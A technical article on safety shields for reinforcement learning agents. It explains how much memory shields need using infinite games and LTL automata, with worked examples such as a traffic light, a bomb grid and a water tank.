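# How much memory a safety shield for a reinforcement learner needs, and what sets it

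## Shields, infinite games and four ways to count memory

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Over many rounds the agent adjusts its policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, to collect more reward. Because the agent has to try an action to find out what it does, it makes mistakes while learning, and these can be dangerous. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even an agent acting on everything it has learned comes with no guarantee against unsafe actions.

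A shield is a finite-state program that restricts or corrects the agent's actions at run time so that a formal specification holds. Engineers compute it in advance from the specification and a coarse model of the environment. They use reactive synthesis, in which an algorithm turns a specification into a program that satisfies it whatever the environment does. Many specifications refer to past events, so the program has to keep some record of them. The theory of infinite games supplies both the synthesis algorithms and exact bounds on how much memory a correct strategy needs. These bounds answer a question that is close to, but different from, how big a shield must be, and explaining the difference requires some definitions.

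### The learning loop and the shield's place in it

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, a function that gives the probability distribution over next states for each state and action, and a reward for each transition. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

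"Markov" means that the distribution over next states depends only on the present state and action, so an agent that sees the full state doesn't need to remember earlier states to predict the next one. Safety rules, however, often depend on the past. If a valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened, whether it may be closed now depends on when it opened. Unless the state includes that information, something has to keep track of it.

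*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields as small circuits that correct the outputs of a hardware design too complex to verify. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) added a shield to the reinforcement learning loop and described two places to put it.

A pre-shield reads the latest observation before the agent decides and gives it a list of allowed actions to choose from. This works well with learning algorithms that have a "masked" version, which takes a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. A post-shield checks the agent's chosen action, passing it through if it is acceptable and replacing it if it is forbidden. It can therefore also guard an agent whose training is over and whose policy no longer changes. When a post-shield replaces an action during training, the algorithm should credit the reward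 to the replacement. Otherwise, as Könighofer and colleagues explain, the set-up muddles the learning signal.

Alshiekh and colleagues argue that a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs still converges with a shield, because the environment and shield together form a larger MDP. This argument holds only if the learner can observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. A shield with many states may therefore give the learner many more situations to learn about, in addition to needing more hardware to store.

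### One robot and several kinds of rule

One of the test environments in that work is a nine-by-nine grid with walls, coloured regions and four bombs. The robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. A standard language for such rules is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds to "and", "or" and "not" a few operators about time: X ("at the next step"), G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). If b stands for "the robot is on a bomb", the rule becomes

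G(¬b ∨ X¬b ∨ XX¬b)

or in words: at every step, the robot is off the bombs now, or at the next step, or at the one after.

This is a safety property, because any run that breaks it does so at a definite moment, the third step in a row on a bomb, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. "The robot eventually reaches the charger", written F c, is a liveness property. The robot may still arrive however long it has already taken, so no finite part of a run can prove a violation, as Alechina and Logan observe in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*. Adding a deadline, as in "reaches the charger within 30 minutes", makes it a safety property, but checking it requires storing a clock.

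Both kinds, and their combinations, are omega-regular specifications, which are sets of infinite runs that a finite automaton can recognise. An automaton reading an infinite run never reaches a last state, so acceptance must depend on something else, usually on what occurs infinitely often. There are several conventions for defining acceptance. We can compare them by giving the robot a charger and placing it in a building with k rooms, each with a call button.

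- A Büchi condition marks some states and requires the run to visit them infinitely often. The robot keeps coming back to the charger.
- A parity condition puts a number on every state, and a run is good if the highest number it sees infinitely often is even. With 2 on the charger and 1 everywhere else this is the Büchi condition again. With 3 on the bombs, the robot must also, from some point on, stop stepping on them.
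- A Streett condition consists of k pairs. For each room, if someone presses the button infinitely often, the robot visits the room infinitely often.
- A request-response condition also has k pairs, but it looks at each press separately: every press in a room is eventually followed by a visit to that room.
- A Muller condition lists the sets of colours that a good run may see infinitely often. If rooms a, b and c have a colour each and the list contains {a, b} and {c}, the robot must settle into visiting a and b for ever without c, or c for ever without the other two.

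(Some works use the lowest number for parity, *Window Parity Games* (2016) among them. Nothing of substance depends on it.)

Computer scientists call a Streett condition "strong fairness". Fairness here means that any process making requests infinitely often is served infinitely often, not that people are treated equally.

The Streett and request-response conditions are easy to confuse, but request-response is stricter. A robot that answers every press satisfies both conditions on the same pairs. If a visitor presses the button in room 4 once and the robot never goes there, the request-response condition fails, but the Streett condition can still hold because the button was not pressed infinitely often. Adding or deleting a finite beginning never changes whether a run satisfies a Büchi, parity, Streett or Muller condition. *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023)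 calls such conditions prefix independent. Request-response conditions and most safety rules lack this property, and a machine that enforces them has to keep track of which requests are still open or how long the robot has been sitting on the bomb.

The families also overlap. Every parity condition is a Streett condition (*Parameterized complexity of games with monotonically ordered ω-regular objectives*, 2017), and a Streett condition with a single pair is equivalent to a parity condition with three numbers (*Improved Algorithms for Parity and Streett objectives*, 2014). Any difficulty with Streett conditions comes from having many pairs.

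### Games, strategies and memory

A shield with an absolute guarantee must prevent even unlikely accidents, so synthesis replaces chance with an opponent. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone in a crosswind. In the MDP, a drone that heads north ends up in the cell to the north with probability p and in the cell to the north-east otherwise. In the game, the environment picks one of the two cells, and the drone has to be safe either way.

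A two-player game on a graph has a set of vertices, each belonging to either the controller or the environment. A token sits on a vertex, and the player who owns that vertex moves the token along an outgoing edge. The moves continue forever and form an infinite path called the play. The controller wins if the play satisfies the condition. A strategy is a function from finite histories to next moves. A controller's strategy is winning from a vertex if every play that starts there and follows the strategy satisfies the condition. The controller's winning region is the set of vertices from which it has a winning strategy. For all the conditions above, exactly one of the two players has a winning strategy from each vertex.

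Since histories can be arbitrarily long, a strategy in this sense is an infinite object. The simplest finite kind is the positional (or memoryless) strategy, which looks only at the current vertex. More generally, a finite-memory strategy is a small machine with a set M of memory states, one of them initial, and two functions:

- an update function, which takes the current memory state and the edge just travelled and returns the new memory state;
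- a next-move function, which takes the current memory state and the current vertex and returns the edge to take.

With one memory state the machine is a positional strategy. Randour (2025), in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, gives about the smallest example in which one state falls short. For the robot, the example is a corridor between room a and room b, both of which it has to visit infinitely often. A positional strategy chooses the same door every time the robot is in the corridor, so the robot never visits the other room. Two memory states, "last visited a" and "last visited b", are enough, and *Characterising memory in infinite games* (2022) gives two as the exact requirement for this condition, whatever the building's layout. Tossing a coin in the corridor would also work with probability one and no memory, but that is a weaker guarantee than winning every play.

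The number of memory states depends on what the update function may read. Some authors let it read every edge, others only the colours on the edges, and Randour warns that results can differ considerably between the versions.

The other is that memory states count only what the position does not already show. If we split the corridor into two vertices, "corridor, coming from a" and "corridor, coming from b", the robot can win with a positional strategy. It still uses the same information about the past, but that information is now stored in the graph instead of the machine. Shield synthesis does the same on a large scale. A specification automaton reads the run and records what the rules need to know about the past, and the game is played on pairs of an automaton state and a state of the environment model. A safety game needs no further memory on those pairs, but we can infer little from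 this about the size of the shield.

### Four numbers for one shield

The first shield in Bloem and colleagues' paper is a good test case because it is small. A controller runs the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never have green at the same time. Both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. The shield monitors the controller and corrects it when it breaks a rule. The shield is implemented as a circuit of logic gates and latches, which store one bit each.

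| Count | What it measures | Traffic-light shield |
|---|---|---|
| States of the specification automaton | What the rules need to know about the past | 3, plus an error state |
| Memory states of a winning strategy | What a controller must remember, beyond the position it sees, to satisfy the rules | 1 |
| States of the shield as constructed | The internal states of the machine that synthesis produces | Up to 64 in six latches; 3 after merging equivalent states and dropping unreachable ones |
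| Storage size | The bits, table entries or gates that hold the machine | 5 latches and 41 gates after circuit optimisation |

The 1 in the table refers to the strategy of keeping both lights red for ever, which satisfies all three rules and needs no memory. It is useless as a shield, and Bloem and colleagues explicitly rule it out by requiring a shield to change the controller's output only when it has to. To meet that requirement here, the shield must track which road had green a moment ago, which takes three states. The requirement therefore accounts for the entire gap between 1 and 3, while the gap between 3 and 64 comes from the construction. Even the optimised circuit has five latches, although two would be enough to distinguish three states.

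Gaps of the second sort can grow without limit. *Memory Reduction via Delayed Simulation* (2011) describes a family of request-response games in which every positional strategy wins for the controller, so the controller needs no memory. The standard method, which translates the game into a Büchi game and solves that, still yields a strategy with at least 2^k memory states for k request-response pairs. The algorithm's output therefore overstates the required memory by a factor exponential in k.

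Storage size does not track the number of states in a rule's automaton. One of Bloem and colleagues' benchmarks requires something to happen within 256 steps. Its automaton has 259 states, and its shield takes 18 latches and 134 gates. A more intricate rule, with a bound of 16 steps, has an automaton of only 18 states, but its shield takes 18 latches and 13,140 gates. Part of that difference may be due to the tool, an early prototype not tuned for circuit size. Still, the direction of the difference makes sense, because most of the 259 states are the values of a countdown, which a small circuit can implement.

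Randour makes the same criticism of the theory in general. A strategy that must wait N steps before each move formally needs N + 1 memory states, though an engineer would just write a counter. *Taming Infinity one Chunk at a Time* (2025) proves that for some strategies of this kind, any machine that keeps the counter in its memory states is exponentially larger than the binary encoding of the counter's bound. Conversely, a positional strategy has a single memory state by definition, but its next-move function may be a lookup table with an entry for every vertex of an enormous graph.

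The known bounds are on the number of memory states a winning strategy needs. *The memory of ω-regular and BC(Σ₂⁰) objectives* (2025) uses "the memory of a condition" to mean the smallest number of memory states that is enough in every game with that condition. This number is one for parity and grows exponentially for Streett conditions. These are worst cases over all graphs, for a player who sees the whole position and only has to win. A shield works on one particular graph, may see only part of the position, and has to leave the agent as much freedom as it safely can. Whether the memory bounds ever decide if a shield is small enough to deploy, or whether the automaton, the construction or the storage becomes the limiting factor first, is therefore an open question that has to be settled case by case.

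## From formula to automaton: the memory a specification forces

Two finite histories are interchangeable under a specification if exactly the same continuations are acceptable after both. The specification automaton must reach different states after histories that are not interchangeable, so it needs at least one state for each group of interchangeable histories. This minimum is a few states for typical rules in the shielding literature, but billions for some short formulas.

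### Formulas as states

A deterministic safety automaton reads one letter per step, which lists the propositions that are true at that step, such as "the robot is on a bomb". Each state has exactly one successor for each letter, and one state is an error state that a run can never leave. A run satisfies the specification if it never enters the error state. Alshiekh and colleagues start their synthesis from such an automaton because known algorithms can compute one from any LTL safety formula.

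The easiest of these algorithms to follow uses formulas as states. Each state is the formula that the rest of the run still has to satisfy. To find a successor, the algorithm replaces propositions by true or false according to the letter, turns Xφ into φ, and treats Gφ as "φ now, and Gφ again from the next step". Take the bomb rule G(¬b ∨ X¬b ∨ XX¬b) and call it R:

- From R, a letter without b leads back to R. A letter with b leads to R ∧ (¬b ∨ X¬b), so the robot must be off the bombs at one of the next two steps.
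- From R ∧ (¬b ∨ X¬b), a letter without b leads back to R. A letter with b leads to R ∧ (¬b ∨ X¬b) ∧ ¬b, which simplifies to R ∧ ¬b.
- From R ∧ ¬b, a letter without b leads back to R, and a letter with b leads to "false", the error state.

The result is three states and an error state. The three states correspond to zero, one and two consecutive steps on a bomb.

Without the simplification in the middle step, the formulas can keep growing and the construction may never end. Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis*, merge two formulas into one state if they are equivalent in propositional logic when each temporal subformula is treated as a variable. This also limits the number of states. If the original formula has n distinct subformulas that are either atomic or begin with a temporal operator, every state is a Boolean combination of n variables.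 A Boolean combination is determined by which of the 2^n truth assignments make it true, so there are at most 2^(2^n) states. For the bomb rule, n is 4 and the bound is 65,536, while the automaton has four states.

Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, reach a doubly exponential bound by another route. They first build a nondeterministic automaton whose states are sets of subformulas that must all hold from now on. There are exponentially many such sets. When the formula contains an "or", this automaton guesses which side will come true. A deterministic automaton has to track every guess that could still be correct, so its states are sets of these sets, which adds the second exponential.

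Model checking, which searches a finished system for violations, can often avoid the second exponential because a nondeterministic automaton is enough for the search. Kupferman and Vardi show how to use one for the safety formulas that people naturally write. Synthesis is more constrained, because a controller must act before it can know which of the automaton's guesses was right. A "good-for-games" automaton is a compromise that may guess as long as it can settle each guess from the past alone. *How Deterministic are Good-For-Games Automata?* (2017) proves that these automata also need doubly exponential size for some LTL formulas. For the formulas in the proof, a finite part of every run settles whether the property holds, so liveness is not the cause.

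### One state per residual

Let L be the set of infinite runs that satisfy a specification. The residual of L after a finite history u is the set of continuations that are still acceptable:

u⁻¹L = { w : uw ∈ L }

Under the bomb rule, all histories that obey the rule and end off the bombs have the same residual, however long they are. Histories that have already broken the rule share the empty residual. Histories that obey the rule but end with one or two steps on a bomb have two further residuals, one for each case. The rule therefore has four residuals, and its automaton has four states. In general, the smallest deterministic automaton for a safety language has exactly one state per residual, and the empty residual, if there is one, is its error state.

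The automaton cannot have fewer states than L has residuals. Suppose the histories u and v lead to the same state. From there the automaton processes any continuation w in the same way, so it accepts uw exactly when it accepts vw. Hence u⁻¹L = v⁻¹L. So histories with different residuals must lead to different states.

One state per residual is enough. The automaton starts in L and, on reading the letter a, moves from u⁻¹L to (ua)⁻¹L. This transition is well defined because (ua)⁻¹L is the set of words w for which aw lies in u⁻¹L, so it depends only on the current residual and a, not on the history u. A run reaches the empty residual exactly when one of its finite prefixes has no continuation in L. For a safety language, this happens on exactly the runs outside L.

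The proof doesn't use a formula, so the lower bound depends only on the specification, and no better translation can reduce it. A translation can still produce more states than necessary. Kupferman and Vardi give the example G(p ∨ (Xq ∧ X¬q)), a needlessly complicated way to write Gp, since q can't be both true and false at the next step. Both formulas have two residuals. If a translator produces extra states for the longer one, a minimisation step can merge them afterwards, which for safety automata takes polynomial time in the size of the automaton.

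### Repeating a bit after n steps

Suppose the environment shows one bit per step and the agent must repeat each bit n steps later. If e means "the environment shows 1" and a means "the agent outputs 1", the rule is G(e ↔ Xⁿa), where Xⁿ stands for n copies of X. The formula's length is proportional to n. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026), a paper on a tool that synthesises controllers from LTL, uses the case n = 1 as its introductory example, where the winning strategy is to store the previous bit.

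Once n steps have passed, the agent must still output the environment's last n bits, in order. Each of the 2^n possible sequences has a different residual, because for any two of them, some output is correct after one and wrong after the other. (The first n steps, when the agent has fewer bits left to output, add another 2^n − 1 residuals, and the error state adds one.) For n = 20, 2^n is about a million states, yet 20 bits of memory are enough to hold the sequence, dropping the oldest bit and adding the newest at each step.

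A correct shield here needs at least 2^n states, and no shortcut like keeping both traffic lights red reduces that number. If a post-shield has fewer states and its agent always proposes 0, two different sequences of n bits must leave the shield in the same state. If the environment shows only zeros afterwards, the shield produces the same n outputs in both cases. But the sequences differ in at least one place, so at least one of those outputs is wrong for one of the sequences. The same argument applies to a pre-shield, because its list of allowed actions must contain only the correct bit.

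### Has this block appeared before?

Now let the environment send blocks of n bits with a marker # before and after each one. At some point it sends a query marker & and one more block. The agent must answer on the last bit of that block, with yes if the block has appeared before and no otherwise. Only the first query counts. Kupferman and Vardi use a similar language for their lower bound.

Just before the query, only the set of blocks that have appeared so far matters. There are 2^n possible blocks, so there are 2^(2^n) possible sets. Any two of these sets have different residuals, because some block belongs to only one of them, and a query about that block has opposite correct answers in the two cases. For n = 5, there are 32 possible blocks and 4,294,967,296 sets. A table with one bit per block stores any of these sets in 32 bits, and a few more bits track the block in progress.

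This would prove little if the formula had to list all 2^n blocks, since the formula itself would then be exponentially long. Kupferman and Vardi avoid the list by comparing bits position by position. Slightly adapted to this setting, their formula for "the queried block has appeared before" is

seen = ¬& U (# ∧ Xⁿ⁺¹# ∧ M₁ ∧ M₂ ∧ … ∧ Mₙ)

Mᵢ = (Xⁱ0 ∧ (¬& U (& ∧ Xⁱ0))) ∨ (Xⁱ1 ∧ (¬& U (& ∧ Xⁱ1)))

The first line picks out a block that ends before the query. Mᵢ then compares the i-th bit of that block with the i-th bit after the query marker. The whole rule for the agent is

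seen ↔ (¬& U (& ∧ Xⁿ yes))

Each Mᵢ contains 4i copies of X, so the rule's length grows with the square of n. For n = 5, the rule has 71 copies of X, and its automaton has more than four billion states.

A shield that only has to be correct also needs at least 2^(2^n) states. With fewer, two different sets of blocks would leave it in the same state. The environment could then query a block that belongs to only one of the sets, and the shield would let through the same answer in both cases, which would be wrong in one of them.

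The argument requires that only one answer be acceptable. If we add a third answer, "unsure", that is always acceptable, the automaton still needs all its states, because a wrong "yes" still breaks the rule and a right one doesn't. But a shield that always replaces the agent's answer with "unsure" is correct with a single state. The automaton always needs at least as many states as there are residuals, but a shield that merely has to be correct needs that many only if the rules include no answer that is always acceptable.

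Kupferman and Vardi's lower bound falls slightly short of their upper bound because their formula's length is quadratic in the block size. A formula of length ℓ therefore has a block size of only about √ℓ, which gives a lower bound of 2^(2^Ω(√ℓ)) states against an upper bound of 2^(2^O(ℓ)). (Ω means "at least proportional to", and O means "at most proportional to".) Later researchers closed the gap with formulas of linear length. *From LTL to COCOA without Detours* (2024) uses such a family to show that another, canonical type of automaton also needs at least 2^(2^n) states for formulas of size O(n).

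Tourneur and Duret-Lutz (2017) measured this growth. They implemented three families of lower-bound formulas in Spot, a software library for LTL and automata, after correcting mistakes in two of the published formulas. They then computed the minimal deterministic automata:

| Block size n | Possible sets, 2^(2^n) | First family | Quasilinear formula | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 15 | 19 | 12 |
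| 2 | 16 | 106 | 147 | 82 |
| 3 | 256 | 3,057 | 6,206 | 2,240 |
| 4 | 65,536 | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory |

The automata have more states than there are sets because they also have to check the input's format and the position within the current block. At n = 3 the slowest computation took 55 seconds, and at n = 4 all three ran out of memory.

The second exponential comes from formulas that refer to the future. Kupferman and Vardi note that every safety property can be written as Gφ, where φ refers only to the present and the past. A deterministic automaton for such a formula needs just one bit per subformula, because the new letter and the old bits determine the new bits. With m subformulas that is about 2^m states, a single exponential. But the block task still needs 2^(2^n) states, so any past-only formula for it must have roughly 2^n subformulas.

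### What changes for full LTL

If a formula includes liveness, an error state is no longer enough to define which runs are good. The usual target is then a deterministic parity automaton, which numbers its states and accepts a run if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even. The first half of the residual proof still holds, so the automaton needs at least one state per residual, but the second half fails, and one state per residual may not be enough. Consider the robot that has to visit rooms a and b infinitely often. Every finite history leaves the same continuations acceptable, so there is only one residual. An automaton with one state and one number would accept every run or none. Attaching the numbers to letters instead doesn't help. The numbers for a and b must both be odd, since a run that visits only one of the rooms must be rejected. But then the highest number on a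 run that alternates between the rooms is also odd, so the automaton rejects a good run. Like the robot's strategy in the corridor, the automaton needs a second state to record the last room visited.

Determinisation is also harder with liveness. For safety, it is enough to keep the set of guesses that have not yet failed. For liveness, a single line of guesses has to succeed infinitely often, and a plain set doesn't record whether the successes belong to the same line. The classical solution, Safra's construction, turns a nondeterministic automaton with m states into a deterministic one with m^O(m) states. *Deterministic Automata for the (F,G)-fragment of LTL* (2012) calculates that a formula of length n gives a nondeterministic automaton with O(2^n) states, which Safra's construction turns into a deterministic one with 2^O(2^(n + log n)) states, which is still doubly exponential.

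Newer translations avoid Safra's construction. The first to do so for the whole of LTL with asymptotically optimal parity automata appeared in *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017). Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques*, describe the route that the strongest synthesis tools now take. The tool first rewrites the formula as a Boolean combination of simpler formulas, each of which has a simple deterministic automaton, and then runs all these automata side by side. The rewritten formula can be exponentially long, which seems to threaten a third exponential. It doesn't produce one, because 2^O(n) automata with 2^(2^O(n)) states each have a product of size

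(2^(2^O(n)))^(2^O(n)) = 2^(2^O(n) · 2^O(n)) = 2^(2^O(n))

and only the constant in the exponent grows. Lidell and Piterman (2026), in *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA*, extend an optimal translation to formulas that mix past and future operators, and build states only as the user needs them.

The worst-case size of the automaton is doubly exponential for full LTL, as it is for safety. But Duret-Lutz and colleagues point out that the polynomial-time minimisation available for safety automata does not carry over to deterministic Büchi automata in general. In practice, this makes it harder to tell how much of an automaton's size comes from the specification and how much from the translation when the specification includes liveness.

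### The rules that shields enforce

The specifications in shielding papers look very different from the block task. Many are invariants, such as "the water level never falls below one litre". The automaton for an invariant Gp needs one state and an error state, because obeying the invariant requires no knowledge of the past.

*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that combines an invariant with a rule about the next step. The environment picks an integer x and the system picks an integer y. Whenever x is at least 10, y must be at most x. Whenever x is below 10, the next y must be above 9. Although x and y can take infinitely many values, the automaton has only two states and an error state, because it only has to record whether the last x was below 10.

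Short timing rules add a few more states. If a valve must keep each setting for at least k seconds, and the controller acts once a second, the automaton needs k states while the valve is open and k while it is closed. In Alshiekh and colleagues' water-tank example, k = 3, so the automaton has six states plus an error state. A deadline of d steps needs about d states, which is linear in the length of the formula if one writes out all d copies of the "next" operator X.

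Evidence on larger collections is mostly indirect. Duret-Lutz and colleagues count how many formulas are "obligations", meaning Boolean combinations of safety properties and properties of the form "something good happens at least once". Their automata are about as easy to minimise as safety automata. Obligations make up 40 of the 55 specification patterns in a catalogue by Dwyer and colleagues, 16 of 25 formulas collected from the literature, and at least 262 of the 959 specifications in the collection of SYNTCOMP, the competition for synthesis tools. Obligations are therefore common, but the formulas in the lower-bound families are obligations too, so being an obligation doesn't guarantee a small automaton.

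*TempoBench* (2025) reports that controllers synthesised from three SYNTCOMP families have between 7 and 69 states, with a mean of 11.5. The instances are small, with two to four processes or servers in the arbiters and load balancers, and a controller can be much smaller than the automaton of its specification. Křetínský and colleagues observe that solving the game often requires only a small part of the parity automaton, whose full size can be doubly exponential. Their tool builds the automaton piece by piece and stops once it has found a winning strategy. That is enough for a controller, which needs only one way to win, but a shield that leaves the agent as much freedom as possible has to consider more of the alternatives.

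For shields, large automata are more likely to come from the number of rules. If a specification consists of several rules about unrelated parts of a system, each of its residuals combines one residual from each rule, so their number is the product of the rules' residual counts. One valve with a three-second rule needs six states besides the error state. Ten independent valves need 6^10, or about 60 million, although 30 bits, three per valve, can hold the same information.

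## How a safety shield is built, and how many states it needs

A specification automaton detects a violation only when it happens, which is too late for a shield. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must brake long before the edge. How early it must brake depends on the car as well as the rule. Their construction therefore combines the specification automaton with a model of the environment and solves a game on the result. The resulting shield has one state for each pair of an automaton state and a model state, which can be far more states than it needs.

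### From two automata to a list of allowed actions

The model is an abstraction, a coarse finite description that allows every possible behaviour of the real environment. It contains no probabilities and can omit details irrelevant to the rules. An observer function gives each environment state a label from a finite set L, such as "between 41 and 42 litres". Formally, the abstraction is a second deterministic safety automaton that reads the agent's actions and the labels. It enters its error state only if the environment does something the model does not allow.

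Let the specification automaton have states Q, transition function δ_S and safe states F (all states except the error state). Let the abstraction have states Q_M, transition function δ_M and safe states F_M. The construction takes four steps.

**Product game.** The positions are the pairs G = Q × Q_M. In each round the controller picks an action a, the environment answers with a label ℓ, and both automata read the two:

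δ((q, m), a, ℓ) = (δ_S(q, a, ℓ), δ_M(m, a, ℓ))

**Safe positions.** A position is safe if the specification still holds or the abstraction has already failed:

F_G = (F × Q_M) ∪ (Q × (Q_M \ F_M))

Without the second part, the environment could win with physically impossible moves, such as emptying a full tank in one second, and often no shield would exist. But relying on it means the guarantee lapses if the real environment ever departs from the abstraction.

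**Winning region.** Start with W₀ = F_G and repeatedly remove the positions that leave the controller without a safe action:

Wᵢ₊₁ = { g ∈ Wᵢ : some action a has δ(g, a, ℓ) ∈ Wᵢ for every label ℓ }

The sets can only shrink and G is finite, so eventually a round removes nothing. The remaining set is the winning region W. Könighofer and colleagues describe an equivalent algorithm that starts from the unsafe states and works backwards, collecting every state from which the environment can force a visit to one already collected. The states it never collects form W. The algorithm takes time linear in the size of the graph.

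**Output.** In position g, a pre-shield gives the agent the list

λ(g) = { a : δ(g, a, ℓ) ∈ W for every label ℓ }

After the agent acts and the environment responds, the shield moves to δ(g, a, ℓ). A post-shield has the same states and transitions. It passes the agent's action through if the action is in λ(g) and otherwise substitutes a fixed member of λ(g). The agent can also submit a ranking of several actions, and the shield then executes the highest-ranked one in λ(g). This gives the agent more control over which action is executed and needs no additional states.

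(Alshiekh and colleagues' formulas let the environment move first in each round, while their diagrams of the example below put the action first. The formulas above follow the diagrams.)

### Why the shield blocks nothing needlessly

From any position g in W, at least one action keeps the play in W whatever the environment does, so the list λ(g) is never empty. A play that starts in W and follows the shield therefore never leaves W. Since W lies inside F_G, the play satisfies the specification for as long as the abstraction holds.

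If the algorithm removed a position in round i, then for every action there, some label leads to a position that was unsafe from the start or was removed in an earlier round. The environment can keep choosing such labels, so it can reach an unsafe position within i steps. The shield blocks an action only if some label after it leads to a position where the environment can force a violation, whatever the agent or the shield does later. No correct strategy can take such an action, so every correct shield has to block it. The shield is therefore maximally permissive, meaning that it allows every action that some correct strategy could take.

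Alshiekh and colleagues prove the same property for the probabilistic setting. They construct a second MDP that fits the abstraction and gives every sequence of labels the abstraction allows a positive probability. If a blocked action were taken in this MDP, every policy from then on would have a non-zero chance of violating the specification. Nothing available to the shield rules this MDP out. The shield is therefore maximally permissive only relative to the abstraction, and a cruder abstraction can make it block actions that are harmless in the real environment.

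The list λ(g) depends only on the current position, so the shield is positional on the product. The agent may choose differently from the list each time it returns to a position, and the play still stays in W. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a simple local mechanism that guarantees global safety. It also proves that no shield can in general be both safe and maximally permissive once the specification tolerates a small probability of harm.

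### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues use a 100-litre hot-water tank as their running example. Once a second, a controller decides whether the inflow valve is open or closed. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and not at all when it is closed. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. The tank must not run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent is meant to learn to save heating energy, but the shield needs no information about heating energy.

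The specification automaton has six states besides its error state. In O1, O2 and O3, the valve has been open for one second, two seconds, and three or more seconds. C1, C2 and C3 are the corresponding states for a closed valve. Closing the valve in O1 or O2 leads to the error state, as does opening it in C1 or C2, or a level below 1 or above 99.

The abstraction has 100 states, one for each whole number of litres from 0 to 99, plus an error state. When the valve is open, the level stays the same or rises by 1 or 2. When it is closed, the level stays the same or falls by 1.

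Together the automata have 7 × 101 = 707 pairs of states, of which 107 contain an error state. Alshiekh and colleagues merge these 107 into an error position, where the specification has failed and the abstraction has not, and a "paradise" position, where the abstraction has failed and the controller has won. That leaves 6 × 100 + 2 = 602 positions. Six have level 0 and never occur in play, because reaching level 0 already leads to the error position.

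The fixed point takes two rounds on the remaining 594 pairs:

- The first round removes six pairs from which the next second can bring disaster. In C1 and C2 at level 1, the valve has to stay closed and the tank may run dry. In O1 and O2 at levels 98 and 99, it has to stay open and the tank may overflow.
- The second round removes three more. C1 at level 2 can lead to C2 at level 1, and O1 at levels 96 and 97 can lead to O2 at levels 98 and 99.

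A third round finds nothing to remove. The winning region keeps 585 of the 594 pairs, and the output rule gives the following lists:

| Valve history | Winning levels | Shield allows "open" | Shield allows "close" |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1 (open for 1 second) | 1–95 | always | never |
| O2 (open for 2 seconds) | 1–97 | always | never |
| O3 (open for 3 or more) | 1–99 | up to level 97 | from level 4 |
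| C1 (closed for 1 second) | 3–99 | never | always |
| C2 (closed for 2 seconds) | 2–99 | never | always |
| C3 (closed for 3 or more) | 1–99 | up to level 93 | from level 2 |

The switching limits, 93 and 4 litres, match those Alshiekh and colleagues report. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds and can let in 2 litres per second, so the level can be at most 99 − 3 × 2 = 93 litres when it opens. Once closed, it must stay closed for three seconds, and the tank can lose 1 litre per second, so the level must be at least 1 + 3 × 1 = 4 litres when it closes. The table also shows that a cautious abstraction can make the shield block safe actions. If the real tank's level never rose by more than 1 litre per second, opening the valve at 94, 95 or 96 litres would be safe, but the shield would still block it.

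The limits for keeping the valve open or closed differ from the limits for switching it, which is easy to get wrong when writing the rules by hand. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) restates the tank's rules as one formula per action, each about the present and the past. Its formula for "open" requires a level of at most 93 even if the valve is already open. Suppose the valve opens at level 93 and the level rises to 95. The formula for "open" then fails because the level is above 93, and the formula for "close" fails because the valve has been open for only one second, so the agent has no allowed action. Solving the game prevents this kind of mistake, because every state in the winning region has at least one allowed action.

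### Six memory states, or two

Alshiekh and colleagues report the figure of 602. The counts of six and two below follow from the rules in their paper, by the arguments given here, but don't appear in it.

The shield reads the water level at every step anyway, so it doesn't have to store it. What remains is the valve's history, which has six possible values, one for each residual of the timing rule. (Read literally, the LTL formula leaves the very first setting free, which adds a seventh residual before the first step. The automaton in the paper has no such state.)

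A maximally permissive shield that reads only the level needs at least six memory states. All six histories can occur at a level of 50 litres, because the level may stay the same whether the valve is open or closed. With five memory states, two of the histories would leave the shield in the same state at the same level, and it would give the same lists from then on. But any two of the histories require different lists, either immediately or within two seconds. In O1 and O2, for example, the valve has to stay open now, but one second later only the agent that started in O2 may close it. If the shield can also read the valve's current setting, it needs only three states, one each for one second, two seconds, and three or more seconds.

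If the shield only has to be safe, two memory states are enough. In "filling", it keeps the valve open until the level reaches 90 and then changes to "draining". In "draining", it keeps the valve closed until the level has fallen to 10 and then changes back. Once the cycle is running, the level stays between 10 and 91. Filling takes at least 40 seconds and draining at least 80, so the timing rule holds with a wide margin.

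One memory state is too few, because the choice between open and closed then depends on the level alone. At level 1 the valve has to be open, since the tank might otherwise run dry, and at level 98 it has to be closed. Wherever the level starts, the environment can therefore move it one litre at a time until it reaches two neighbouring levels, i and i + 1, where the strategy opens the valve at i and closes it at i + 1. From there, the environment raises the level by one litre whenever the valve is open and lowers it by one whenever it is closed, so the valve changes setting every second and breaks the timing rule.

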